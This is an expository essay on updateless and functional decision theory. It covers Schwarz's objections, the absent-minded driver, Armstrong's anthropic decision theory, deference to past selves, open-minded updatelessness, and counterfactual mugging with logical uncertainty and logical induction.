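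Schwarz denies that this makes such an agent more rational. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, he argues that an agent directly controls only its present choice and should treat its future acts like those of someone else. Two prisoners who both defect would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone, so on Schwarz's view neither chose badly. If an agent's instances are like the prisoners, the agent may want to bind its successors for the same reason that a firm wants a contract with its supplier, and wanting a contract doesn't suggest a flaw in the firm's theory of choice.

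Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* adds a case that is a problem for any unrestricted version of the third step. Suppose someone gives bad options to agents that follow FDT and excellent options to agents that follow causal decision theory. An engineer who expected this should not build an FDT agent, and an FDT agent that foresaw it would have reason to turn itself into a causal one. One can construct a similar case against any theory, so if needing to be bound were always a defect, every theory would have it.

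One commenter replied that no decision theory could solve such a problem, so it should not count against FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise limit their claims to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in that problem. Schwarz doubts that both sides can agree on which problems are fair. To a causal decision theorist, even Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff depends on a box's contents, which the agent cannot affect.

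### Only the actual situation counts

Schwarz objects to the last step with a case in which a blackmailer could ruin you but will go away for good if you pay $1. Under FDT you should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz considers this insane, because "not being blackmailed isn't on the table" once the threat has been made.

Schwarz rules out two easy explanations for refusing the blackmailer's demand. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so even someone who would refuse may face the demand. You are also certain that nothing similar will ever happen to you again, so refusing cannot build a useful reputation. He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

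Whether FDT agents do better depends on what one compares, so the claim that they do doesn't settle the matter either. If both kinds of agent face the same blackmail demand, the causal agent loses $1 and the FDT agent is ruined. Over whole lifetimes, an FDT agent may do better if others recognise it as one, because fewer people try to blackmail it. Schwarz prefers to compare theories across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them, but he admits that he cannot prove this is the right test.

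He also gives an example in which he thinks FDT agents do worse on either comparison. A man knows that having a child would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT ruled out having the child, the man would probably never have been born, so under FDT he should have the child. He then makes himself miserable because of a choice his father made before he was born.

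One commenter argued that the example is inconsistent if father and son must choose alike, because an endless line of ancestors would each need the same reason to have a child. Schwarz replied that he meant the dependence between their choices to be likely, not certain. The example mainly concerns how broadly FDT defines "the same decision". A rule that told the man to follow the best policy for his own instances would not automatically count his father among them.

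Schwarz suggests another way to build agents that resist blackmail: change what they care about. A proud agent that would rather bring the blackmailer down than submit has an ordinary causal reason to refuse, as do two prisoners to stay silent if each minds the other's sentence as much as their own. All these agents prefer the consequences of what they do, so they aren't deferring to a policy. Schwarz concedes that such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

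Soares and Fallenstein give a more general reply to the objection. They argue that an agent that selects policies can always act as though it had updated on its observations, but an agent that updates cannot always act as though it had selected a policy. Let V(π) be the ex ante value of policy π, and let ρ be the policy that an updating agent ends up following. The agent that selects policies also considers ρ, so the best policy it can find is worth at least V(ρ).

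This proves that an agent that selects a policy does at least as well, measured by V, as one that does not, provided both use the same prior and the same estimates of what follows from a policy, and selecting a policy takes no extra computation. However, Schwarz objects that an instance that knows its situation should not use V. By the standard of the instance that Omega asks for money, keeping the $10 is better. A policy-selecting agent has that option but cannot take it under its rule. Each agent therefore cannot do what the other's standard requires, and the inequality does not show which standard is right.

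Another reply is that the instance may not know its situation as well as it thinks. A commenter on Schwarz's post quoted dxu, a LessWrong user, who argued that if you face the demand, you might be a hypothetical version of yourself that the blackmailer is considering. If you refuse, dxu wrote, you are very likely that version. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real version of himself and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. But some agents can't tell which instance they are, and for them even the argument from the actual situation can support the ex ante policy.

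### The absent-minded driver

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the standard example in *On the interpretation of decision problems with imperfect recall* (1997). A driver will pass two junctions on her way home. Leaving the road at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The junctions look the same, and she will not remember whether she has already passed one.

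Always leaving is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. She can do better by randomising. If she continues with probability p at any junction, she passes both with probability p² and leaves at the second with probability p(1 − p). The policy is worth

p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now suppose she has adopted that policy and finds herself at a junction. She always reaches the first junction, and she reaches the second two times in three. Weighting the junctions by how often she reaches them, she thinks it is 3/5 likely that this is the first and 2/5 likely that it is the second. She then reconsiders p for the rest of the drive. If this is the first junction, p is worth 4p − 3p². If it is the second, p is worth 4 − 3p. The average is

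(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²,

which is highest at p = 1/3. Switching from 2/3 to 1/3 seems to raise her expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at every junction gets only 1 on average, less than the 4/3 she started with. She has learned nothing unexpected, since she knew all along that she would reach a junction.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The absent-minded driver* (1997) that she has miscounted what she controls. At a junction, she can decide only what to do there. She should hold the other junction's probability at 2/3 and ask whether a different probability q would be better at this one. If this is the first junction, continuing leads to a second choice worth (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 4 = 2, so q is worth 2q. If it is the second, q is worth 4 − 3q. The average is

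(3/5)(2q) + (2/5)(4 − 3q) = 1.6,

whatever q is. She has no reason to abandon her policy.

Schwarz's premise, that an agent controls only its present choice, therefore supports the ex ante policy here, but only weakly, because the driver is indifferent between all values of q and has no reason to choose 2/3 in particular. However, 2/3 is the only probability she could expect to follow at both junctions without wanting to change it. If she expected to continue less often, she would prefer to continue, and if she expected to continue more often, she would prefer to leave.

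### Changing beliefs about which instance one is

A policy that passes this test is *ratifiable*, meaning that an agent that expects to follow it sees no better act when it chooses. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that the best ex ante policy is always ratifiable when everything that depends on the agent's policy is an exact copy of the agent. For this result to hold, the agent has to reason causally and weight its possible locations by how often it expects to be in each, as the driver did. Philosophers call this weighting *thirding*.

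Cooper and colleagues asked how far the result extends. In their problems, an agent chooses a probability for each of a finite number of actions. Other parts of the world, which they call dependants, act with probabilities that a dependence function determines from the agent's. A dependant might be a copy, a twin or a predictor. The main model has a single observation, but an extension handles several by considering each in turn with the rest of the policy fixed.

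They give several ways of forming suitable beliefs:

- If the dependence function is a polynomial with no negative coefficients, the agent can suppose that the dependant samples some simulations of it and responds to what they do. It then gives some probability to being one of those simulations.
- If the function is smooth (differentiable), the agent can use simulations that match only the effect of small changes to its policy. It can also skip the simulations and weight each dependant by how strongly it responds to such changes.
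- If the function is merely continuous, the agent can use better and better approximations. Some sequence of ratifiable policies for these approximations approaches the best policies for the original problem.

With the polynomial and smooth methods, a policy is ratifiable exactly when no small shift towards any action would raise its ex ante value. The policy with the highest ex ante value is therefore always ratifiable.

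Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with twins called Dorothea and Theodora. Dorothea chooses once. Theodora chooses twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does and 0 if only Dorothea does. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, then each time Theodora chooses, she cooperates with probability

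F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora acts just as she would if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, did what most of them did with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea gives herself only a 1/7 chance of being real. Her policy has an ex ante value of 3F(p)² + 2(1 − p), and three policies are ratifiable:

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Ex ante value |
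|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last is the best policy available to her, and the middle one is the worst. Both pass because a tiny change in p at either point doesn't change the value, so she is indifferent between the two actions. Causal reasoning with these beliefs therefore permits the best policy but doesn't select it. An agent that wants the best one must still compare the ratifiable policies from the ex ante standpoint.

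The method has limits. Cooper and colleagues prove that if dependence functions can jump, as when a predictor reacts only once some probability passes a threshold, there is a problem whose only best policy is not ratifiable under any reasonable beliefs of this kind. Beliefs are "reasonable" here if the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy that might exist, believes that its action makes the same action by the copy more likely, and gives no probability to being somewhere it could never be. The method also requires a dependant that acts several times to randomise afresh each time.

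Even where the method works, an agent must accept some odd beliefs, such as that it might be part of a predictor that may not be simulating anyone. Twins who wear different-coloured shoes may each have to give some probability to being the other, although each can see her own shoes. In counterfactual mugging, the instance that sees heads would pay if it thought it had a 50% chance of being Omega's simulation in the tails branch, since paying would then be worth $45, as it was before the toss. But it would pay because it now expects to gain, not because it is deferring to a policy, and an instance as sure of being real as Schwarz is would still refuse.

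### Deciding without those beliefs

Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017) describes how to make decisions without assigning probabilities to which instance one is. His main example is Sleeping Beauty, who goes to sleep on Sunday and wakes on Monday. If a fair coin landed tails, a drug erases her memory of Monday and she wakes again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she doesn't know which day it is, and philosophers disagree about whether she should assign heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3.

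Armstrong asks instead what she should pay for a coupon that is worth £1 if the coin landed tails, given that she gets the same offer each time she wakes. Suppose all the money goes to a cause that every instance of her supports. If the price is x pounds, the policy of buying is worth

(1/2) × 2(1 − x) + (1/2) × (−x) = 1 − 1.5x,

so she should buy below £2/3. If she cares about the average gain of the instances in each branch instead of the total, the policy is worth (1/2)(1 − x) + (1/2)(−x) = 1/2 − x, and she should buy only below £1/2. She bets as if she accepted one of the disputed probabilities, but her values determine which one. The probability of the coin itself remains 1/2 throughout.

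Armstrong gets from Sunday's calculation to the choice on waking by assuming that an agent can commit itself to a future decision unless its later instance forgets the commitment or has different preferences. This resembles resolute choice. Armstrong suggests that an agent might keep such a commitment simply by deciding to be consistent.

In some versions of the story, however, there is no earlier self to commit to a policy on Sunday. A machine creates one person if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. Armstrong covers this case by adding the principle that agents facing identical choices with identical consequences and probabilities should decide alike, however the situation arose. The newly created people should therefore act as if an earlier self had committed them to a policy.

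Armstrong and Schwarz disagree about whether an instance should follow a policy it isn't bound to. Both think that how a situation arose is generally irrelevant to what one should do in it. Schwarz concludes that an instance has no reason to honour a commitment that would have helped it earlier. Armstrong concludes that someone without an earlier self should still act the same way as someone who had one.

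For agents that are not identical, Armstrong relies on *self-confirming linkings*. A linking is a restriction on which combinations of decisions two agents can reach, and it is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to make it true. In a prisoner's dilemma, "we will decide alike" is self-confirming because two players who believe it will both cooperate, but "we will decide differently" is not, because two players who believe it will both defect. An agent following anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility given the linking, using ordinary probabilities. For the absent-minded driver, linking the decisions at the two junctions directly gives an expected payoff of 4p − 3p², which is highest at p = 2/3.

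Armstrong claims that following this theory brings certain gains, not that it is the ideal theory for agents that differ. He notes that causal decision theory can also be seen as relying on a self-confirming linking. Two players who believe they decide independently will both defect, and nothing that happens will prove them wrong. No causal argument could persuade either to adopt the cooperative linking. But Armstrong argues that if they had a common ancestor, it would clearly want both to adopt that linking.

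## Deferring to a common ancestor, and how much to forget

Instances of one agent always share a common ancestor, an earlier state from which they all descend. *Richard Ngo's Shortform* describes updateless choice as a way of taking that ancestor's advice. Ngo calls the idea vague and speculative, but it gives an instance a fairly definite procedure to follow.

Ngo starts with two agents, A and B, who would both gain by cooperating over a long series of actions. Each will have many chances to gain a little at the other's expense. An agreement of the form "if you do X, I'll do Y" can't cover chances that neither has thought of. Ngo thinks they would do better to agree that each will follow the advice of a third party, Z, as long as the other does. When an unforeseen way to cheat comes up, Z will advise against it. A and B don't need to contact Z, provided each can work out what Z would say.

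If A and B can barely communicate, they need a Z that both would think of independently, even if someone else would give better advice. One way to find such a Z is for each agent to set aside information piece by piece until it could no longer tell whether it was A or B. Both then arrive at the same less informed agent and get the same advice. Ngo sees UDT as the special case in which agents choose Z this way. If A and B are branches of one agent, the easiest Z to choose is their last common ancestor. Agents with separate histories must also make sure that they set aside roughly the same things, or else pick an adviser who is not an ancestor of either.

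The forgetting is temporary. According to a forum comment on counterfactual mugging, the instances first reduce themselves to a shared state of knowledge and all arrive at the same strategy from it, then each applies that strategy to what it alone knows. The instance that Omega asks for $10 has to set aside only one bit, the result of the coin toss.

### A tree with two tosses

Suppose an agent will see two fair coin tosses. Call its state before either toss the root. After one toss it is in state H or T, and after two it is in HH, HT, TH or TT. Different pairs of final instances have different common ancestors:

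| Instances | Last common ancestor | What they set aside |
|---|---|---|
| HH and HT | H | The second toss |
| TH and TT | T | The second toss |
| HH or HT, with TH or TT | The root | Both tosses |

Now suppose Omega asks HH for $10. In one version of the game, Omega gives $100 to HT if HH would have paid. In the other version, the $100 goes to TT instead. The value of paying depends on which adviser does the calculation:

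| Adviser | Reward goes to HT | Reward goes to TT |
|---|---|---|
| HH itself | −$10 | −$10 |
| H | +$45 | −$5 |
| The root | +$22.50 | +$22.50 |

H thinks HH and HT are equally likely, so for H the first version is ordinary counterfactual mugging, and paying is worth $45. The root gives each a probability of 1/4, so it values paying at half that amount, but it still recommends paying. In the second version, H has already ruled out TT, so it expects a 50% chance of losing $10 with nothing in return and recommends refusing. HH can therefore coordinate with HT by consulting H, but it has to go back to the root to coordinate with TT.

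HH could also forget its observations in a different order. If HH and TH forget their latest observation first, they have to go back to the root before they become indistinguishable. If they forget the first toss instead, they can stop there, because both saw heads on the second. But no agent ever knew only the second result, since nobody saw the second toss before the first.

These two advisers can disagree. Suppose Omega gives $8 each to TH and TT if HH would pay $10. From the root, paying is worth (−10 + 8 + 8)/4 = $1.50. The adviser that knows the second toss was heads leaves out TT and gets (−10 + 8)/2 = −$1.

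When information can be dropped in several orders, Ngo suggests using all of them and following the combined advice of the resulting council. He doesn't specify how to combine it. Here, averaging the two values gives $0.25 in favour of paying, while a vote would be tied. The instances would need to settle on the same method, again without talking.

### Choosing whom to follow

An agent can forget too much, even though the root gave good advice in both versions of Omega's game. In practice, an agent that knows too little has too many branches to plan for, so it cannot compute a good policy or even write one down. A forum comment points out that UDT in its pure form gives the agent no choice about how much to forget, because the agent must pick its policy from a position of maximal ignorance.

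An agent can also forget so much that it no longer knows what it wants. For example, an executor who aims to carry out a dead friend's wishes can describe this aim only in general terms before reading the will. Instances that have read different wills will want different things, so an adviser that has read none of them must find a compromise. Another forum comment suggests that an instance of this kind of agent, which takes its goals from its surroundings, might stop listening to its less informed adviser, which could naturally limit how far back the agents go for advice.

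An adviser that knows too much has the opposite problem. H already knows that the first toss was heads, so it gives no weight to what happens after tails.

According to the comment about UDT's maximal ignorance, choosing what to forget means choosing whom to follow. An agent that forgets something becomes a particular, more ignorant agent, but it can instead work out what that agent would decide and do that. The instance then chooses whose decision to follow rather than making the original decision itself, and it has to choose for reasons other than what that decision will be. HH would not be deferring to anyone if it picked H over the root because H would let it keep the $10.

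Alice and Bob still need to coordinate on which adviser to follow, because they could choose different sensible advisers and end up pressing different buttons. A common ancestor helps because it is an obvious choice, but a tree with many tosses has many ancestors to choose from.

### Observations the ancestor did not plan for

So far, the ancestor has known everything its successors might observe. Diffractor, who proposed the local affineness condition, distinguishes plannable observations from unplanned ones. An observation is plannable if the agent can decide in advance how to react to it, as with a coin toss, and unplanned if the agent can't or didn't.

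Unplanned observations include many of the numbers that an agent uses to select its policy. Diffractor's examples include how useful it would be to make a sandwich when one is in the kitchen but not hungry, and how much one's decisions in wartime affect the chance of war. The agent has observed such a number in the sense that it would have acted differently if the number had been different, but its policy contains no entry for it. The number often comes from a long calculation, so an agent can be ignorant of it even when it knows all the relevant facts.

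The agent could try to add an entry for every estimate it might reach. But to fill in those entries, it would need to know, for example, how its action when it estimates some influence at 0.03 affects its results when it estimates the same influence at −0.02. Learning this would be a new observation that the agent had not planned for. Diffractor concludes that no agent can plan its reaction to everything.

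This is an argument for leaving some decisions until later. Suppose rain is 50% likely. Carrying an umbrella is worth 6 in any weather, and going without is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. An agent that has to choose before seeing the weather takes the umbrella and gets 6. An agent that waits to look outside gets 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 on average. In general, for any value f(x, y) that depends on a state x and an action y,

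max over y of E[f(x, y)] ≤ E[max over y of f(x, y)].

A policy written in advance can match the right-hand side if it has an entry for each state x. It can do better if it changes the probabilities, as when Omega predicts the policy. But the agent needs to have thought of the relevant states and to know how its policy affects them.

Instances that have made different unplanned observations may also disagree about what their actions affect, and so work against each other. Diffractor's attempt to deal with this is an algorithm called UDT1.01, which consults different selves about different effects of the same action. For each effect, it defers to the most recent self that could still have committed to an action in advance and had not yet seen the effect:

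- For effects on the future, this is the present self.
- For effects on the past, such as a prediction someone has already made, it is the past self that expected the present choice to affect it.
- For effects on other branches, it is the latest self that did not know which way things would go.

Under the rule, an agent therefore judges its effect on another branch using the beliefs of their last common ancestor. In the two-toss tree, HH would use H's beliefs to judge its effect on HT, the root's beliefs to judge its effect on TT, and its own beliefs to judge what comes next.

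Diffractor explains why other selves would be unsuitable to defer to. A self in another branch could never have bound this one, and its beliefs may be impossible to reconstruct. The agent can't access its future selves' beliefs. A past self that has already seen the effect would no longer care about it, and a very early one would prefer to commit later, with more information. The algorithm also corrects for cases where a past self expected the present one to make predictable mistakes, such as overlooking the special power of an early commitment. Committing early can work better than waiting when an opponent can see present commitments but isn't clever enough to predict what the later self will do.

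The agent may not need a complete policy to work out how much an action matters to other branches. Diffractor borrows an idea from infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which agents plan for the worst case among several possible environments. After an observation, such an agent keeps two numbers that ordinary updating discards: how likely it was to reach its current situation, and how much expected utility comes from the cases in which it never got there. In counterfactual mugging, these numbers are 1/2 and $50 for the heads instance in an environment where Omega pays on tails.

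An ancestor can also use rough estimates. It might believe that keeping secrets generally benefits it, even when revealing one looks like a good idea, without knowing which situations the benefit comes from. Under local affineness, the agent with ten binary choices needed about a million numbers to describe how every choice affects every other situation. Diffractor's method reduces this to thousands if the agent's past selves track only how later choices affect their own prospects.

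An agent using UDT1.01 weighs the advice of its past selves but doesn't always follow it. For example, Diffractor says that a promise suited to situations where one life is at stake need not hold when the whole world is at stake. He proved that the algorithm does at least as well as its competitors in a certain sense, but only under assumptions he considers worryingly strong. He says he is still somewhat confused about when an agent should defer to its past self.

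### Soto's trade-off

Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on updatelessness, argued in 2024 that an agent faces a trade-off whichever adviser it chooses. When an agent lets its actions depend on a fact, it can respond better to the world, but it may stop coordinating with instances for which the fact is different. HH can use its knowledge of the first toss to win a bet on it. If it also uses that knowledge to decide whether to pay Omega, TT will not get the $100.

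If the agent knew it would face only those two situations, it could plan to use the first toss for the bet and ignore it when Omega asks for money. Soto accepts this, but points out that agents usually don't know which situations they will face or how a given fact might help.

Soto argues that learning everything first and deciding afterwards what to use only postpones the problem. If that decision depends on the facts the agent has learned, the agent has already given up the benefit of coordination. Otherwise, the agent is just following a policy it could have chosen without those facts.

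An agent can also ignore some facts and use others. Soto notes that these intermediate positions can't all be ranked by how updateless they are. In the two-toss tree, an agent that ignores only the first toss is neither more nor less updateless than one that ignores only the second.

Soto also worries about bad priors. An agent that commits to maximising value under its present prior may be stuck with beliefs it formed before it understood its situation. Its prior can include the possibility that it is wrong, but it can't include everything, and Soto expects a realistic prior to stop being adequate well before the agent knows enough to commit forever. He describes Diffractor's results as promising but says they depend on not too much information being harmful to learn.

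Yudkowsky replied that an agent afraid of information did not match his understanding of updatelessness. In his view, learning means reacting to new information as one's past self would have wanted in that branch. An agent that learns this way never needs to stay ignorant, because what it learns does not disrupt its coordination with its other instances. The only exception he allowed was when a perverse agent specifically punishes others for knowing something, and loses by doing so.

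Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn and plan to act on what it learns, and admitted that describing such agents as scared was a caricature. But the agent must still decide in advance whether a later action should depend on a given fact, and Soto argued that no rule can settle this for every prior. An agent with a poor prior may decide badly, and agents with different priors may make incompatible decisions, which is a particular problem in bargaining.

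Yudkowsky's reply is correct if the prior is the standard, as Soares and Fallenstein's inequality implies. Soto objects that the prior may be a poor guide to how well the agent will actually do, and the inequality does not rule that out.

A forum post proposes a compromise in which a small adviser with little computing time recommends policies to a larger agent. The adviser learns much more slowly than the agent, so if it recommends paying Omega, the agent will keep paying for a long time, until the adviser changes its recommendation. A reply argues that the agent doesn't face a simple trade-off between updating and not updating, because it can know a fact, choose a policy for responding to it without using that knowledge, and then apply the policy immediately. An agent therefore need not avoid learning a fact in order to coordinate, but it still has to choose the policy well without using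 the fact.

### When the ancestor's prior is wrong

*Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, describes a game that lets us calculate how much utility an agent loses by having a bad prior. Alice is driving towards another driver, and each can dare or swerve. Alice sees the other driver's move before she makes her own. She gets 0 if she dares and the other swerves, −1 if she swerves and the other dares, and −10 if both dare. The other driver is either an ordinary opponent, who predicts her policy perfectly and dares only if she would swerve in response, or a "crazy" one, who always dares.

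If Alice's policy is always to dare, ordinary opponents swerve and crazy ones crash into her. If she meets a crazy opponent with probability p, her expected payoff is −10p. If her policy is instead to swerve when she sees the other driver dare, both kinds of opponent dare and she gets −1. Always daring is therefore better only if p is below 1/10.

Suppose Alice's ancestor believed that 2% of opponents were crazy, when the true figure is 30%:

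| Share of crazy opponents | Always dare | Swerve if the other dares |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (the ancestor's prior) | −0.2 | −1 |
| 30% (the true share) | −3 | −1 |

The ancestor recommends always daring, and an instance that defers to it loses 3 on average. An instance that chooses its best response after seeing the other driver's move loses only 1. If the ancestor had been right about the 2%, deferring would have saved 0.8.

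The policy still applies after Alice sees the other driver dare. She can infer that this opponent is crazy, since an ordinary one would have swerved, but the policy already covers this case and tells her to dare. If the ancestor had been unsure how common crazy opponents were, it could have planned for its successors to estimate their share over many encounters and start swerving if it turned out to be high. An ancestor that was certain of the 2% would have no reason to plan for this.

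An agent that defers to its prior can keep losing money even when the prior is accurate. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega returns a week later, asks for money again, and explains that it is using the same coin toss. Under the prior, the toss still has an even chance of either result, so paying looks as good as it did the first time. An instance that paid $10 a week would be $520 poorer after a year, and paying again would still look good under the prior.

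Macé and colleagues consider an ancestor that had never even thought of crazy opponents. A "closed-minded" updateless agent would ignore the new possibility and keep to its plan. An "open-minded" one asks what prior it should have started with if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now, and follows the best policy under that prior. If Alice thinks she should have given the two kinds of opponent equal probability, daring is worth −5 and she swerves. If she thinks she should have given crazy opponents 2%, she still dares, even though she has just watched the other driver dare. Revising the prior is therefore different from ordinary updating, which would make her swerve in both cases.

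A commenter on *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. The reply was that the agent gives up nothing when judged by the prior it now thinks it should have had. The reply also described open-mindedness as a form of deference, because an agent that commits while recognising that it isn't fully aware is deferring to a future self that will know more.

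However, others can exploit an open-minded agent. If Alice will swerve once she thinks of crazy opponents, an ordinary opponent can dare to make her think of them. She then gets −1, even though that opponent would have swerved against a closed-minded Alice. Macé and colleagues show that no agent can always avoid such exploitation while also following the best policy under its revised prior. They prefer following the best policy and accept that others can sometimes exploit the agent. They don't settle how an agent should work out which prior it ought to have had, and Alice's choice depends entirely on whether that prior gives crazy opponents a probability above or below 10%.

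## Deferring to an earlier self that knew less mathematics

Alice's ancestor had never thought of crazy opponents, but an ancestor can also have every relevant fact and still not have worked out what follows from them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the example of a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure what it will output because its input depends on a coin toss we didn't see, or because it calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even and we haven't done the calculation ourselves. Our uncertainty about the coin is empirical, so we have to look at the coin to remove it, but we can remove our uncertainty about the digit just by thinking. This second kind is called *logical uncertainty*, meaning uncertainty about what follows from what we already know.

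An ancestor has more trouble planning for successors that learn by thinking. It is also less clear which ancestor those successors should consult.

### Mugging with a digit of pi

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces Omega's coin with a distant digit of pi. An even digit takes the place of heads, where Omega asks for $10, and an odd digit takes the place of tails, where Omega may give $100. (Nesov again used larger stakes.)

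An agent that has not calculated the digit gives each parity a probability of 1/2, so it values the paying policy at $45, as with the coin. But nobody knows the coin's result until it lands, whereas the digit has always been fixed. "Before you knew" can therefore only mean a stage in someone's thinking, and a faster thinker passes that stage sooner. The agent could even calculate the digit after hearing Omega's request and before answering.

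Such an agent might seem able to win either way by paying only if it finds that the digit is odd. If the digit is even, the agent discovers this and keeps its $10. If the digit is odd, Omega predicts the agent's choice by running the agent's program, which computes that the digit is odd and outputs a decision to pay, so the agent gets $100.

Nesov's Omega isn't fooled by this. It finds the step in the agent's program that checks the digit's parity, replaces the answer with "even", and runs the altered program. The altered program refuses to pay, so the agent gets nothing when the digit is odd.

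A commenter objected that there is no fact about what a program would do if an odd digit were even, just as there is none about what it would do if 1 were even. The result depends on how Omega edits the program, and an agent that knew Omega's method could rewrite itself to produce whatever answer Omega rewards. Omega can avoid this problem by predicting only what the agent would do if *told* that the digit is even, because it can then run the unaltered program with that statement as input. Nesov also suggested treating the digit's position as random, so that learning Omega picked the 10,000th digit, which is 8, instead of the 10,001st, which is 5, is an ordinary observation, like seeing a coin land heads.

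### Writing a program for later

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* separates the self that can't calculate the digit from the one that can. An agent has to write a program that will face Omega later, and it will collect whatever the program earns. The program will have as much computing power as it needs, so the agent only has to decide whether it should pay when asked. With the smaller stakes, this amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $100 if the digit is odd and loses $10 if it is even. An agent that thinks the two are equally likely will accept, so it will write a program that pays. But when Omega asks for the money, it may be as obvious to the program that the digit is even as that 2 + 2 = 4, and the program would then be paying for the sake of a world it knows to be impossible.

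One commenter thought using a digit of pi instead of a coin breaks an assumption behind UDT. With a coin, the agent has a fixed set of possible worlds and only learns which one it is in. When the agent learns a digit of pi, it can discover that some of those worlds were never possible, which gives it a reason to re-evaluate its whole policy. The commenter leaned towards not paying.

Even if the program should pay Omega, it shouldn't ignore the digit altogether. Suppose someone offers $10 for correctly naming the digit's parity. A program that guesses earns $5 on average, and one that calculates the digit earns $10. The early agent can work this out without knowing the digit, so it wants a program that calculates the digit for an ordinary bet but disregards the result when Omega asks for money.

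*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes an attempt to build such an agent at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studied the theory of AI. The early agent chooses a program to run instead of an answer to give. To compare programs, it gives weight to several mathematical theories, including one in which the digit is even and one in which it is odd, although one of these must be inconsistent. It samples random proofs within each theory to estimate the utility of running each program. According to the notes, the method handles both Omega and the ordinary bet with suitable weights.

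### Garrabrant's delegation argument

Scott Garrabrant explained in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) why it is so much harder to plan for successors that learn mathematics:

1. Standard models of updateless agents assume that the earliest self already knows all of mathematics. Its successors see more of the world, but they are no better at reasoning.
2. The earliest self can therefore write a table with an action for every possible observation, and its successors can follow the table blindly.
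3. If successors also learn mathematics, they become more capable than the self that plans for them. The early self can't hold a table that covers everything they might work out, so it has to choose a complicated program for them to run.
4. The early self is then handing control to a more powerful agent that it does not understand.

Garrabrant calls this a problem of *robust delegation*, or how a limited agent can get a more powerful one to do its bidding. In most applications, the limited agent is a human and the powerful one is an AI system.

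He argued that an agent can avoid all conflict between its earlier and later selves only if a single centre of control guides it throughout. That centre must be simple enough for the early self to follow, and the late self must keep using its greater abilities on the centre's behalf. The program that pays Omega and calculates ordinary bets looks easy to write only because we described both situations in advance. A real successor will meet situations nobody has described, and the early self would need a reason to trust it there.

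### Probabilities for unproved statements

An early self that plans for both parities needs to assign probabilities to statements it can't yet prove. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. In logic, every statement implies every true statement, so if the 87,653rd digit is 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is 7. A perfect reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

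*Logical induction* assigns probabilities to unproved statements and improves them over time. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false, and the share's price on day n is the reasoner's probability for the statement that day. Meanwhile, a slower process proves theorems. The market counts as a logical inductor if no trader using a reasonably fast strategy (one that runs in polynomial time) can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Suppose the price of "this digit of pi is a 7" stayed at 30 cents for one distant digit after another. A trader who sold a share each time would make 20 cents on average, so the price has to settle near 10 cents unless there is some quick way to predict the digits. Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets this condition, but it is too inefficient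 to be practical. It also makes no decisions, so someone still has to build an agent around it.

One idea for getting a suitably ignorant earlier self was to show the inductor no theorems. *Universal Inductors* describes such an inductor, which assigns probabilities to infinite strings of 0s and 1s. To make it reason about arithmetic, we let each bit stand for a statement and condition on the theorems of arithmetic.

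One attempt at a decision theory had a universal inductor choose a policy before seeing any theorems. The policy assigned an action to every list of facts the agent might prove, and the agent then proved what it could and looked up its action. The inductor was supposed to be unsure about the digits of pi, and so give weight to both odd and even values. But a universal inductor favours strings that a short program can generate. A short program can generate all the digits of pi, while a string that matches pi for a million places and then differs usually needs a longer one. A powerful enough inductor therefore predicts distant digits correctly without being given any axioms of arithmetic. Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi requires an adviser that is unsure what a calculation will output, but this inductor is instead unsure which mathematical theory it is dealing with.

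### Letting an early stage choose

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) gets its ancestor by consulting a logical inductor before it has run for long. Suppose the inductor will run for n steps before the agent has to act. At an earlier step, f(n), its prices select a policy that says how to use the prices at step n. In simplified notation, with P(n) for the prices at step n:

- At step f(n), select the policy π that maximises E(u | the agent selects π), using the prices P(f(n)).
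- At step n, take the action π(P(n)).

If the inductor can't work out Omega's digit within f(n) steps, the early prices put each parity at about 50 cents and the agent selects a policy that pays. It still pays at step n, even if the price of "the digit is even" has risen to $1 by then. For an ordinary bet, the early stage can make use of what its successor will know by selecting the policy "bet on whichever parity has the higher price at step n". Demski notes that in the known examples the good policies are mostly short programs that leave the hard thinking to the later stage. This is fairly close to the simple centre of control that Garrabrant wanted.

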